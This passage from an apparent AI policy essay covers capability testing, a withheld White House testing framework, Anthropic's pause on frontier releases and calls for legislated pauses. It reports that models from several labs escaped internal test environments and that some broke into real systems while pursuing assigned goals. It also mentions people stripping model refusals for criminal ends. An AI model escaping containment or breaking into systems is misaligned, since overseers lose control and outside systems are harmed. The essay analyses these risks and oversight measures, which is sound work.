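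A threshold based on tested capability could avoid the problem with the EU's rule, because a test can show that a fine-tuned model is able to carry out serious attacks however little computing power the fine-tuning used. But someone has to submit the model. A person who removes a model's refusals for criminal purposes won't do so, and the government can't require Moonshot to. The clearinghouse may reduce the risk from open weights more than testing does, because once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it with any model.

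The testing process is hard to judge because the government has kept the details secret. Officials said they had finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they hadn't published it. It was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice and asks which models it covers and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments.

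That description has some merit, because the June directive imposed a licence requirement only ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming one. A company that remembers this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. The administration still says it would rather cooperate than regulate. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president repeated this on September 29, when the White House announced a further order and an accord with AI companies on "super intelligence".

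### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026, Anthropic held back models without a government order. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which weren't good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage.

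The same essay announced a separate delay, which CyberScoop conflates with the pause on general release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks applies to training the next model. The pause on general release has no fixed end and depends on the classifiers.

The pause fits Anthropic's practice of releasing versions with safeguards, since a stronger model needs stronger safeguards, and Anthropic can start or end the pause whenever it likes. But defenders without vetted access have to wait along with everyone else. Outsiders can't tell how long the pause should last, because the essay's description of the problem includes no figure for how often the classifiers fail or how good they need to become.

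The main objection is that a model can do harm before the public gets it. Employees use it, it runs as an agent on the company's systems, and it may help to train the next model, often with fewer safeguards than a public version. CyberScoop reports that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and that some broke into real systems while pursuing an assigned goal.

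Better misuse classifiers would do little to prevent a model from escaping. Anthropic designs them to stop users with bad intentions, but in an escape the model takes the harmful step itself, and the user may be an honest researcher. Anthropic could therefore meet its condition for resuming public releases without making internal use any safer.

Amodei partly accepts the objection in his essay. Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It will try a two-week wait before using frontier models to train later ones. It has given "employee-like access" to outside evaluators, including SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

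These evaluators see much more than an outside red team with a few days of access, but Anthropic still decides whether to hold a model back. Amodei wants legislation to change that for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development. According to CyberScoop, he would let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted, and he prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power because pauses reward companies for making their models safer. A pause in training would also address the internal risk more directly than a pause in release, because employees could lose control of a trained model before it is released.
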